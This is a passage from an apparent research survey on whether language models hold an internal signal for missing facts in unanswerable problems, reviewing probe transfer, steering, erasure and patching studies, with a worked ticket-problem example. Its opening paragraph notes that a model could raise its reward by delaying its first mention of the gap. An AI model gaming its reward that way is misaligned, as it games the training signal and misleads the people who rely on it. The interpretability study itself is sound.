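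A response that first mentions the gap at sentence 10 and correctly abstains gets a reward of about 0.63 if it continues to sentence 40, and about 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention of the gap, but the trained models mostly shortened the reasoning after it. Their reasoning became 44% shorter on average, and they abstained more often. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points, compared with 9 under a simple length penalty.

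## Whether missing information has a representation of its own

A signal that appears when a fact is missing could reflect something broader. It might come from a general state that makes the model hold back from answering for any reason. It might reflect only that the problem looks hard, or that the model's answer would probably be wrong. Or the model might have separate states for different kinds of unanswerable problems, such as one for a missing fact and another for a question that nobody can answer.

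Researchers can test these accounts by training a probe on one kind of question and running it, unchanged, on another. Suppose a probe has learned to tell underdetermined maths problems from solvable ones. The accounts then predict roughly these AUROCs on new material:

| New test | One "do not answer" state | Difficulty or low confidence | A state for missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other maths problems with a missing fact | High | High | High |
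| Passages that lack the answer | High | High | High, unless each ground has its own state |
| Questions nobody can answer | High | High | Near 0.5 |
| Inconsistent problems | High | High if the model finds them hard | Near 0.5 |
| Hard solvable problems against easy ones | Near 0.5 | High | Near 0.5 |

Most published tests belong in the first three rows, where general reluctance and low confidence predict the same results. Tests in the last row distinguish between these two explanations and don't need unanswerable questions.

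Results can fall between these predictions, because a model may have both a shared state and specific ones. Suppose any missing fact moves the hidden state 1 unit along a shared direction. A gap in a maths problem also moves it 3 units along a maths direction, and a gap in a passage moves it 3 units along a passage direction. All three directions are at right angles. The total shifts are then (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and the cosine between them is 0.1. If random variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a difference-of-means probe would have an AUROC of about 0.99 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.59 on the other, so a transfer test would barely detect the shared direction.

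### Probes across six datasets

Kamiński and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind. They used six models and six datasets, two for each of three kinds of unanswerable question. SUM and UMWP contain maths problems, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue contain questions about passages, and SelfAware and KUQ contain questions that nobody can answer. They trained a probe on one dataset, froze it, and scored it on all of another.

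| Training and test data | Range of AUROCs |
|---|---|
| SUM and UMWP, in both directions | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, in both directions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen using four datasets | 0.66–0.94 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen using six datasets | 0.38–0.94 |
| Maths and MuSiQue, layer chosen using six datasets | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

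Probes transferred within a ground in every model. The maths result is fairly impressive, because UMWP has school problems and SUM has competition problems. But the two datasets share the same categories of fault, which cover more than missing facts, so a probe that detected any defect in a problem would also transfer well between them.

Transfer between maths and passages depended heavily on the layer. For each model, Kamiński and colleagues chose the layer with the best average score when training and testing on the same dataset. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ to that average changed the chosen layer in three models, including Qwen3.5-9B, where it moved from layer 20 to layer 29. The lowest score between maths and SQuAD 2.0 then dropped from 0.66 to 0.38.

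A score of 0.17 is far worse than guessing, and none of the three accounts predicts such a reversal. The probe must have relied partly on something that correlates with unanswerable questions in one dataset and with answerable ones in the other.

Before the first run, the researchers set a rule that they would count the datasets as having separate representations if the average score across datasets was 0.65 or lower, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. Four of the six models met the rule, two of them narrowly. All six met it when the researchers chose each layer using only the training dataset. But the rule pools every pair of datasets, so meeting it doesn't show which grounds differ.

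Probes trained on several kinds of question at once gave stronger evidence of a shared signal. For Gemma 4 31B, a probe trained without maths scored 0.78 on maths, one trained without passages scored 0.94 on passages, and one trained without SelfAware-type questions scored 0.81 on those. These figures are upper bounds because the researchers reported the layer that did best on the test data.

### Why the separation is unresolved

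Probes trained on SelfAware score near chance on SUM, but this doesn't establish that the model has a separate state for questions nobody can answer. A probe can score well on SelfAware by learning the style of its questions, which wouldn't help on SUM's minimal pairs. Such a probe would fail on SUM even if the model had a single state for all unanswerable questions.

KUQ has the same flaw, so Kamiński and colleagues supplemented it with other checks:

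| Model | SelfAware to SUM | Same, word-count information removed | KUQ to SUM, six-dataset layer | KUQ to SUM, four-dataset layer | Extra angle | Extra angle, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.68 | +5.2° | −2.1° |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 | +8.2° | −0.4° |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 | +5.8° | −1.8° |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 | +6.2° | −2.4° |
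| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +15.9° | +0.6° |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.71 | +10.0° | +1.4° |

Transfer from SelfAware to SUM improved in every model, and by more than 0.2 in three of them, when the part of each hidden state that word counts could predict was removed. So at least in those three, the original probes had probably failed largely because they had learned wording. The remaining part of the hidden states must overlap with whatever separates solvable from unsolvable maths problems.

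If questions that nobody can answer have their own state, SelfAware and KUQ should transfer to each other better than SelfAware transfers to maths after word-count information is removed. This held in four models, although the difference in Qwen3.5-9B was only 0.02. In Gemma 4 31B the order was reversed, with transfer scores of 0.86 from SelfAware to maths and 0.78 between SelfAware and KUQ.

The last two columns compare directions instead of scores. For each dataset, Kamiński and colleagues took the difference between class averages as the direction. They measured the angle between the direction for unknowable questions and the plane containing the maths and passage directions, then subtracted the angle between the maths and passage directions. A positive result means that the direction for unknowable questions is further from that plane than the other two directions are from each other.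 In the original space, all six models had positive results. After rescaling, none had a clearly positive result, and three had clearly negative ones.

Rescaling matters because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose one number in the hidden state has a standard deviation of 1 and another, which follows the style of the text, has a standard deviation of 10. A missing fact in maths shifts the pair by (1, 0), and an unknowable question shifts it by (1, 5) because it also differs in style. The angle between these shifts is 79°. Dividing each number by its standard deviation turns the shifts into (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the angle falls to 27°. The angle was large before rescaling mostly because of a style difference of only half a standard deviation.

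Kamiński and colleagues call the separation unresolved, which seems right. Even within one model, the checks can support different conclusions. In Gemma 4 31B, removing word-count information from SelfAware suggests a shared state, while KUQ's score of 0.45 at both layers suggests a separate one. Settling this would take unknowable questions with matched wording. For example, one question could ask how many adult tickets the theatre sold last night, given the prices, the total number of tickets and the takings. It could be compared with a version about a night ten years from now that leaves out whatever can't be known yet.

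### Passage directions and subjective questions

Lavi and colleagues tested transfer the other way and got a more encouraging result. They applied difference-of-means directions learned from passage questions to SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions include subjective and philosophical ones. With the original thresholds, the F1 scores were only 46 to 57. After they reset the threshold using SelfAware examples, the scores were 71 to 79, depending on which passage dataset had supplied the direction. On questions that rest on a false assumption, the scores were 59 to 62 even with a new threshold.

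This is compatible with the near-chance transfer from SelfAware to SUM, partly because transfer doesn't have to work equally well both ways. A probe trained on SelfAware can rely on differences in style instead of any shared signal. Passage questions have no such differences, so a direction computed from them is more likely to include the shared signal, which may also be present in SelfAware. Lavi and colleagues also never tested maths problems, so the two studies don't have conflicting results for any pair of datasets.

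The method also favours a general signal, because Lavi and colleagues kept whichever direction most increased abstention. They would not have kept a direction that tracked missing information but had little effect on the reply.

The choice of classifier affects transfer even among passage datasets. On datasets they were not trained on, logistic regression detected 30.2% fewer unanswerable questions on average, while difference of means detected 7.4% fewer. A failed transfer may therefore reflect the features the probe uses more than the model's representations. It may also reflect a badly placed threshold, which would lower the detection rate but leave the AUROC unchanged.

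An F1 score in the seventies is also weak evidence of a shared state, because the wording of SelfAware's questions nearly reveals which ones are unanswerable. The passage direction might happen to separate factual questions from philosophical ones. Testing it on SUM's minimal pairs could rule that out.

### Ambiguous questions and unfamiliar names

Itai and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly. They built pairs of questions from shared templates and changed only the part that gives a reason to abstain. To make a question ambiguous, they removed a qualifier or replaced the topic with a name that has several meanings. To create a gap in the model's knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one, so "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" became a question about *Starlight Reverie*.

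They computed each direction in Qwen3-4B from 64 pairs, using the final token of the prompt. For the layers where each direction had the most effect on abstention, the cosine between the ambiguity and unfamiliar-name directions was 0.163. The two are nearly perpendicular, at about 81°, but two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero, so 0.163 is too large to be a chance alignment between random directions.

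Neither comparison establishes how much the two states share. Hidden states vary along a few dominant directions, so even unrelated differences can have a cosine well above 0.02. Noise, by contrast, makes a shared direction look less shared. This is a particular concern for the ambiguity direction, because the averages of clear and ambiguous questions were never far apart relative to the spread within each group. Kamiński and colleagues found an angle of 14° to 29° between directions computed from two halves of the same dataset, which gives an idea of how large the effect of noise can be, though their datasets were larger.

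The cosine between the two directions rose towards the deeper layers. The model may detect ambiguity and unfamiliar names separately, then combine them as it prepares a reply. If so, whether missing information has its own representation would depend on the layer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar combination across a wider range of refusals, with distinct directions that all have much the same effect on behaviour.

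Neither direction is about a missing fact in a calculation. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) has the closest ambiguity examples, which are questions that lack a time or place. "Who was the president in 1989?" is clear except that it omits the country, which is a lot like omitting the takings.

Zhang and colleagues found that linear probes could separate ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy in three models. They then looked for the individual numbers in the hidden state that mattered most, which they call ambiguity-encoding neurons. One was enough in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and three were enough in Llama 3.1 8B. The same neurons appeared in both datasets, and a probe trained on only those neurons in one dataset also worked on the other.

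That would be a very compact representation of missing context, but it might instead reflect the question's length. The datasets clarify a question by adding a qualifier, as in "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?", so the clear version is usually longer. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over every token in the prompt instead of using only the last token's.

Mistral's ambiguity neuron is number 2070. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a massive activation, an extremely large value that appears on only a few tokens, at the same position in Mistral 7B. If one token has a value of 300 there and the rest are near zero, the average across tokens is about 30 for a 10-token prompt and 20 for a 15-token prompt, so it would depend on the prompt's length and not on its meaning.

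The pattern across layers also fits this explanation. Mistral's massive activations form in layer 2 and stay roughly constant through most of the later layers, while the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' probes rises quickly in the early layers and levels off before layer 5. Their check for false alarms, in which the Mistral probe correctly classified at least 96% of TriviaQA questions as clear, doesn't rule the explanation out because trivia questions tend to be long. Reading the last token, or using pairs of questions of equal length, would be a better test.

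The most fully described mechanism concerns unfamiliar names. According to Itai and colleagues' summary, Lindsey and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a circuit that makes a model decline to answer by default. Features that indicate a known entity suppress this circuit and let the model answer. If those features activate for a name the model knows little about, it invents an answer.

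This mechanism has no obvious way to detect a missing fact in the ticket problem, because the theatre has no name and the model knows what tickets are. Giving the theatre a famous or invented name should change the known-entity features without changing whether the facts determine the number of adult tickets. Deleting the takings should change whether the facts determine that number without changing the features. If a supposed missing-fact signal rose when the problem was complete but the theatre's name was invented, it would be detecting unfamiliarity.

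### Difficulty and low confidence

A model can also hold a rough estimate of whether it will get a problem right. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, measured this without training a probe. They asked the model whether it could answer a given question accurately and read the probability of "Yes" before it generated any text. They then averaged this probability across several layers and tokens, with most of the weight on the last layer and the last token.

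Three models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters had average AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.67 across two sets of factual questions and GSM8K. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.668 on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues call a question "non-answerable" if the model gets it wrong, so the GSM8K score measures how well the model predicts its own mistakes on solvable problems.

That is far below the scores of about 0.9 or more that probes reach on problems with missing facts. The gap might suggest that the probes detect more than low confidence, but the comparison is loose. Chen and colleagues found their signal without labelled examples, and a trained probe would probably score higher. An underdetermined problem could also lower a model's confidence much more than a hard one does, and so be easier to detect by the same signal.

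Other work, including *No Answer Needed*, uses labeled data to find directions for a model's chance of success. Xiros and colleagues also cite *Confidence Is Not Competence* (2025), in which Sanyal and colleagues found a direction for a model's belief about whether a problem is solvable. "Solvable" is ambiguous here, because a problem can have a unique answer and still be too hard for the model.

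The transfer between UMWP and SUM gives some reason to doubt that difficulty explains everything. SUM's solvable problems vary a lot in difficulty, so a probe that had learned only difficulty from school problems would rank many hard solvable problems above easy ones with a missing fact, which would lower its score. Scores as high as 0.97 allow few such errors, although the scores near 0.77 allow many.

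Researchers could run the missing-fact probe on solvable problems that the model gets wrong. They could also run the confidence score on complete problems and on versions with a fact removed. If the score separated the two sets as well as a trained probe does, there would be little reason to think that missing information has a separate state. A version of the ticket problem with harder arithmetic would help too. Suppose the theatre sold 137 tickets, at 8.35 for adults and 5.60 for children, and took 992.70. These facts still determine the answer, 82 adults, so a missing-fact signal should stay low.

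### Missing facts and contradictions

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model's hidden states distinguish underdetermined word problems from inconsistent ones. In the closest experiment, from *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to label 85 short philosophical statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and recorded the model's hidden states just before it answered.

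Lee then plotted the hidden states along their two main directions of variation. Paradoxes clustered together at several depths, but contradictory and underdetermined statements stayed mixed. This is very weak evidence that the model treats them alike, because the directions along which hidden states vary most may not be the ones that separate the categories. At one of the four depths he plotted, the main direction reflected little more than the vector's overall size. A linear probe separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of up to 79%, but it grouped the other three categories together.

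Only 12 of the statements were underdetermined, and they came from three puzzles. One was about whether a ship is still the same ship after someone replaces every plank. That question stays open because people disagree about what makes something the same ship, not because a number was deleted from the problem.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) offers a behavioural hint that models may handle missing and conflicting premises differently. Its benchmark has 274 problems with one or the other fault, altered in six ways, and no model tested was strong on all six. But the uneven scores could also arise because some alterations are easier to spot.

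Researchers could start with ReliableMath, which records whether each unsolvable problem lacks a condition or contains a contradiction. Xiros and colleagues described both faults to the model in one of their prompts, but their solvability probe doesn't separate them. A simple extension would be to train one probe on problems with missing conditions and another on problems with contradictions, then test each probe on the other kind of problem.

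A cleaner version uses the ticket problem. Every variant starts with a theatre that sold 100 tickets, at 8 for adults and 5 for children. One more sentence gives the takings from either the tickets or the bar. The question is either how many adult tickets were sold or how much the bar took per ticket sold.

| Takings given | How many adult tickets? | Bar takings per ticket sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets, 680 | Solvable: 60 | Underdetermined |
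| Tickets, 900 | Inconsistent | Inconsistent, with the bar takings also missing |
| Bar, 680 | Underdetermined | Solvable: 6.80 |
| Bar, 900 | Underdetermined | Solvable: 9.00 |

A classifier can't identify the underdetermined problems from the word "bar", the number 900 or the question alone. Researchers would leave out the variant with both faults and write many similar problems about other subjects, holding some subjects back for testing. These precautions are needed because perfect scores can be misleading, as they were in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*.

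Researchers could train a probe to separate underdetermined problems from solvable ones, then test whether it also separates inconsistent problems from solvable ones. The probe should score high on this test if the model has a general "do not answer" state, and near 0.5 (chance) if the model has a state specific to missing facts. A second probe, trained to separate underdetermined problems from inconsistent ones, would show whether the model distinguishes them at all. If the first probe scored 0.7 on its test and the second scored 0.9, the model would probably have both a shared signal and signals specific to each kind of problem.

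A transfer score near 0.5 could also occur because the model had not detected the contradiction. Detecting that 900 is too much requires a multiplication, which the model may not do before it starts writing. Some of the inconsistent problems should therefore contain a contradiction that needs no arithmetic, such as a second sentence giving the number of tickets sold as 120. A failure to transfer would also be evidence for separate states only if a probe trained on inconsistent problems could reliably detect new ones.

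## Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can detect a property perfectly even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose the later layers respond to a hidden state h only through one weighted sum, u·h, and a missing fact moves h along a direction v orthogonal to u. A probe with weights along v would detect the missing fact every time. Moving h along v doesn't change u·h, so the reply would be the same with or without that shift.

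A signal like this could easily arise as a language model learns to predict the text of word problems. Partway through the ticket problem, keeping track of whether the takings have been mentioned helps the model predict the next sentence. That record might remain at the end of the prompt even if it has no influence on the reply.

Steering and erasure can show whether a signal matters. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state:

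h′ = h + αv,

where v has length 1 and α sets the strength. If v points from answerable questions towards unanswerable ones, a positive α makes the state look more like that of an unanswerable question. Erasure removes the component along v, in the simplest case with h′ = h − (h·v)v. Steering tests whether the signal can change the reply, and erasure tests whether the model needs it.

| Result | Likely meaning |
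|---|---|
| Neither intervention changes the replies | The model doesn't use this direction at this point, or the intervention was too weak or in the wrong place |
| Steering makes the model decline, but it names no missing fact | The direction affects the decision to decline |
| Steering makes the model ask for the takings although the problem gives them | The direction carries a judgement that a fact is missing |
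| After erasure, the model answers underdetermined problems it used to decline, and still solves complete ones | The model normally relies on the direction |
| The text falls apart | The intervention damaged the model |

### A direction that makes the model decline

Lavi and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions about passages and steered the models at the formatting tokens just before the reply. The table gives abstention rates averaged over their datasets.

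| Strength | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| α = −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The direction clearly controls whether the models abstain, but it is less clear that it represents a judgement that information is missing. A working detector would raise abstention only on unanswerable questions, whereas this intervention made the models decline nearly everything. That result was almost inevitable, because the intervention adds the same vector whatever the question is.

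Suppose a model declines when m + r is above 1.5, where m is its judgement that a fact is missing and r is its general reluctance to answer. For the ticket problem without the takings, m is 1 and r is 0, so the model detects the gap but answers anyway. For the complete problem, both are 0. Adding 2 to either m or r raises the totals to 3 and 2, so the model declines both problems. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from the abstention rate which quantity they had changed, though they might be able to tell from what the model writes when it declines.

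The selection method also favours r, because Lavi and colleagues chose this direction for its effect on abstention across all their validation questions. A candidate direction got as much credit for pushing the model to abstain on an answerable question as on an unanswerable one. The researchers also measured the effect of steering on validation questions, so a large effect was to be expected.

Itai and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B. Adding their directions for ambiguous questions and unfamiliar names increased abstention on the questions that called for it, but also on the matching answerable ones. Random vectors had no effect, so disturbing the model wasn't enough to cause the increase. Each direction also affected abstention for the other causes, as we would expect if they all contained some general reluctance to answer.

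Zhang and colleagues could turn answers into abstentions, and abstentions into answers, by changing only their few ambiguity neurons. They tested the change from abstentions to answers on 500 ambiguous questions per dataset that the models had declined. The rate of direct answers therefore started at 0% and could only go up, so even a disturbance unrelated to ambiguity might have raised it. Applying the same change to other neurons would show how much of the effect is specific to the ambiguity neurons.

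### Declining when the text gives the answer

Steering can unintentionally increase abstention. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions with an "unknown" option, to study attempts to remove stereotypes from models. Some questions come with a text that leaves the answer open, so "unknown" is correct, and others with a text that settles it.

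For the open questions, BBQ's bias score is the share of them the model answers, multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. If p is 0.7 and the model answers 90% of the questions, the score is 0.36. If it answers only 45%, the score drops to 0.18, even though the same share of its answers fit the stereotype.

Li, Song and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, then reduced the hidden states' component along it. In a test covering six categories of question, the model's answer changed to "unknown" on 23.1% of the questions whose text left the answer open, and on 20.8% of the 1,500 questions whose text settled it. Because the two rates were similar, the change on the open questions doesn't show that the model had become more careful about missing information.

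The effect depended on the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of "unknown" answers barely changed in five of the six categories, while the model's other answers became less stereotyped. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction of the same length changed nothing. So a direction can have a real and specific effect on abstention even though it came from a contrast unrelated to missing information. An increase in abstention is therefore weak evidence about what a direction represents, especially if it also occurs on complete problems.

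### Erasing the difference

Erasure avoids one weakness of steering, because it can't push the hidden state further than it would normally go. Slobodkin and colleagues tried erasure on Flan-UL2 with questions from SQuAD 2.0, using *LEACE*, a method that provably stops any linear classifier from detecting a property while changing the hidden states as little as possible. They applied it to the last layer as the model produced the first token of its reply.

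| Flan-UL2 on SQuAD 2.0 | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for recognising unanswerable questions | 50.1 | 31.2 |
| Same, counting any of the three most probable replies | 65.4 | 32.7 |
| Exact match on answerable questions | 87.1% | 82.0% |

These results imply that the model declined less than a fifth of the unanswerable questions after the erasure, down from about a third. Abstentions also became rarer among the runner-up replies. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 5 percentage points, so the erasure also did some other, much smaller damage.

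Slobodkin and colleagues correctly conclude that the erased information influences the model's behaviour, but this result is easy to get at the last layer. *LEACE* gives the two classes the same average hidden state. At the last layer, the model's score for each possible next token is a weighted sum of the hidden state's components, so both classes end up with roughly the same average score for every first token, including the one that begins an abstention. The model would therefore lose some appropriate abstentions even if it had made its decision in a completely different way in earlier layers.

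A more informative test would be to erase the signal at the last prompt token in the middle layers and see whether the model still declines to answer. Later layers might rebuild the signal from other tokens, so researchers may have to erase it in every layer. *LEACE* includes a procedure for this, called concept scrubbing.

### A belief that doesn't affect the answer

Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Confidence is Not Competence*, where steering seemed to change a model's belief but not its behaviour. They labelled maths problems by whether the model had solved them, then selected 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems with matching lengths and topics. A linear probe at the last prompt token could tell the two groups apart with 74% accuracy. The researchers steered along the probe's weights to make problems the model would fail look like ones it would solve.

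| Problems | Probe's estimate of success | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maths | 0.04 → 0.97 | 8.4% → 8.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.11 → 0.95 | 12.6% → 12.8% |
| Coding | 0.08 → 0.96 | 10.9% → 10.8% |
| Planning | 0.15 → 0.94 | 13.1% → 13.1% |

They describe the belief as a passive observer, but these results don't quite establish that. The change in the probe's estimate is partly arithmetic. If the probe computes z = w·h + b, replacing h with h + αw raises z by α‖w‖², so a large enough α will produce an estimate of 0.97 at that layer whether or not any later layer responds.

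Accuracy is also an odd outcome to measure, because a student doesn't learn how to solve a problem by becoming convinced that she can. Her confidence would affect whether she tries, how long she keeps going and whether she admits she can't solve it. For a model, the corresponding outcomes would be whether it abstains and how much it writes.

In the more relevant reverse experiment, Sanyal and colleagues made problems that the model could solve look unsolvable to it, and accuracy didn't change either. If a low estimate of its chance of success normally led the model to decline, it should have declined some of these problems, and its accuracy should have fallen. So the model probably doesn't use this estimate to decide whether to answer. But the estimate doesn't measure whether a fact is missing.

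### Steering that needs an outside detector

Xiros and colleagues measured abstention on maths problems that lacked a condition or contained a contradiction. They steered the model along their solvability direction, their verdict direction (which follows what the model writes about solvability) and a combination of the two. They added these vectors at the tokens of the written solution, so the experiment doesn't test the model's state before it starts solving.

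Qwen3-4B Instruct normally declined 1% of solvable problems, but strong constant steering along the verdict or combined direction raised this to roughly 60% to 80%. The researchers then added a gate, which applied the vector only at tokens where the solvability probe gave a probability above 0.5 that the problem was unsolvable. Gated steering increased abstention on unsolvable problems while declining far fewer solvable ones than constant steering did. It also worked in Qwen3-30B Instruct.

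The gate is a rule outside the model that applies the steering vector based on the probe's output, and the vector makes the model decline. This shows that researchers can connect the signal to declining, but not that the model does so by itself.

In the 30-billion-parameter model, gated steering along the solvability direction alone worked best. But the solvability and verdict directions overlap most in that model, so steering along the first also moves the hidden state substantially along the second. The result is therefore at most tentative evidence that what the model represents about the problem drives its reply. Removing the shared part from the solvability direction before steering would show whether the rest has any effect.

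*Dr. No* (2026) applies similar ideas to models that answer questions about images. In one example, steering replaced a wrong answer with an abstention, and in another it left a correct answer unchanged. These are only illustrations. The same signal transferred better to some other kinds of unanswerable question than to others.

In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering moved the hidden states, as measured by the probes, but had no effect on abstention at any strength, with or without the gate. This was true even for the verdict direction, whose probe predicted the models' verdicts well. Xiros and colleagues infer that these models don't rely on the two directions to decide whether to abstain.

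Steering can work on relatives of these models, since Lavi and colleagues easily used it to change abstention in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The two studies used different tasks, but they also chose their steering vectors differently. Lavi and colleagues picked a direction and layer for their effect on the reply, while Xiros and colleagues picked a layer where the probes were accurate and steered along the probes' weights.

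A probe's weights can be a poor choice for steering. In the earlier example with two numbers, a missing fact raised only the first number, but the best probe had weights of (2, −2) to cancel the effect of length. Steering along those weights would also lower the second number, so the model might not respond even if it responds to missing facts.

### Using values from a real prompt

It would be safer to give the hidden state a value that it takes on a real prompt. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, does this with

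h′ = h + (h₂·v − h·v)v,

where h₂ is the hidden state from the paired prompt. This changes the component along v to exactly what it would be if the model had read the other version. There is no strength to choose, so researchers can't produce an effect just by pushing harder.

Activation patching tests more than a single direction, because it replaces the whole hidden state at a chosen token and layer with the one from another prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applied this to 42 questions about causes that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly with "yes" or "no". Replacing the last token's full hidden state with that of a partner question flipped more than half of the answers, while adding an averaged direction flipped only 19%. Much of the useful information was evidently specific to each question.

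However, the experiment replaced the hidden state in the last layer, where copying it comes close to copying the partner's answer. Researchers need to intervene in earlier layers to find out what a model has computed about a problem.

The experiment closest to a test of missing facts looks at requirements that a question leaves unstated. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models suggest walking because the car wash is close, but the car has to be there. For each of 100 scenarios, the researchers wrote one version that states the requirement and another in which it no longer applies.

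Probes at the last prompt token detected whether the requirement applied, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then inserted the hidden state from the version that states the requirement into the original question. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one by 6.4, which multiplies the odds by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, it changed the log-odds by only −0.07, even though the signal was similarly readable in both models.

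The result for GPT-OSS-20B doesn't prove that the model ignores the requirement. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, explains that if a patch changes nothing, the relevant information was somewhere else, possibly at other tokens or in other layers.

The result for Qwen3-14B is also ambiguous. When the prompt states the requirement, the model may already favour "drive" by the last token, so the patch may have transferred that answer rather than the reason for it. The patch also had little effect on questions where the requirement no longer applied, changing the log-odds by only −0.84. Li, Krishnan and Padman count this as a success because a repair shouldn't break answers that were already right. But if the patched state had encoded the judgement that the requirement applies, the patch should have changed those answers too.

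### Swapping the missing fact

Nobody seems to have published a swap of this kind for missing premises. A deleted sentence has no hidden states to swap, so the experiment needs a minimal pair in which both versions have the same number of tokens. The complete ticket problem and the version in which the bar brought in the 680 would do. The experiment would then go as follows, starting with the sentence about the 680:

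1. Run the model on both versions and save the hidden states for every token of that sentence, in every layer.
2. Run the complete version again, but in one layer replace the sentence's hidden states with those from the bar version.
3. Check whether the model now treats the ticket takings as missing.
4. Do the same in reverse, and check whether the model now answers 60.
5. Repeat this for each layer, and then for the last prompt token instead of the sentence.

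The experiment only works if the model responds differently to the two unaltered versions. If it answers both with a number, researchers could use a finer measure, such as how often the model mentions a missing fact across many short sampled replies.

Swapping the sentence's vectors before the first layer is the same as editing the text, so the judgement has to change to match. After the last layer, the swap can't affect the first word of the reply, because the model computes that word from the last prompt token's vector alone. The sentence's vectors must lose their influence somewhere in between, as information from them passes to later tokens. If swapping the last prompt token's vector starts to change the judgement at about the same depth, that would indicate where the model forms the judgement.

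*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) describes two useful controls for swapping hidden states in maths problems. One replaces them with copies from the same prompt, which should change nothing. The other replaces them with states from an unrelated problem, to test whether any replacement would have the same effect. The ticket problem allows a third control, in which the replacement comes from a version with takings of 650.

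| Source of the replacement sentence | Expected reply to the complete problem |
|---|---|
| The same prompt | 60 |
| "The tickets brought in 650." | 50 |
| "The bar brought in 680." | The ticket takings are missing |
| A sentence from an unrelated problem | No consistent request for the ticket takings |

The version with 650 matters most. If the model answers 50, the swap can transfer a fact without making the model decline. If the model declines that version too, it may have abstained after the bar swap only because the replacement disrupted it.

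Swapping the sentence would show that the model's judgement depends on the fact, but not that the model has a general state for missing information. To test for such a state, researchers could take the hidden state at the last prompt token of a bakery problem that lacks the price of bread, and insert it while the model processes the complete ticket problem. If the model then refused to answer without naming a missing fact, the state would probably encode a general tendency to refuse. If the response listed the price of bread as missing, the state would encode details of the bakery problem. If the response listed a fact about the theatre as missing, even though the ticket problem is complete, that would be good evidence that the state represents missing information and that the model uses it.

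## Using the signal to decide when to ask

A probe's score could help even if the model doesn't use it. A program outside the model can read the score at the last prompt token and choose whether the model answers, abstains or asks for the missing fact. This kind of gate requires no further training of the model, and its operator can adjust how cautious it is. Xiros and colleagues used a similar gate to switch steering on and off.

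### Choosing a threshold

A gate needs a probability that means what it says. A probe with thousands of weights is often overconfident on new problems, so Kamiński and colleagues correct its raw score s with Platt scaling. This method fits two numbers, A and B, on held-out problems and computes

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(As + B))).

Suppose a score of 4 originally meant a 98% chance that a fact is missing, but only 80% of held-out problems with that score are underdetermined. Setting A to 0.35 and B to 0 turns the 98% into 80%. As long as A is positive, a higher score still gives a higher probability, so the scaling doesn't change the AUROC.

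Let W be the cost of a wrong answer and Q the cost of a needless question. If the model always gets an underdetermined problem wrong, answering has an expected cost of pW. Asking is needless only if the problem is complete, so its expected cost is (1 − p)Q. The gate should therefore ask when

p > Q/(W + Q).

For example, if a wrong number of adult tickets would create 9 minutes of extra work for the theatre and a needless question would waste 1 minute, the threshold is 0.1. At p = 0.3, answering wastes 2.7 minutes on average and asking wastes 0.7, so the model should ask. If both mistakes waste 1 minute, the threshold is 0.5 and the model should answer at the same p.

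Kamiński and colleagues mainly used 0.5. They also tried a threshold that depends on the model's accuracy on answerable problems, acc:

τ = (κ + λ − 1 + acc)/(acc + λ).

Here κ = 0.1 is the penalty for asking any question, and λ = 0.7 is the extra penalty for an unnecessary one. The formula gives the break-even point if a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and asking removes all risk of a wrong answer. The threshold is 0.40 for a model with 80% accuracy and 0.25 for a model with 50% accuracy, so the weaker model asks more often. This behavior is questionable, because a clarifying question doesn't help a model that has all the facts but gets the arithmetic wrong.

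### A gate for single questions

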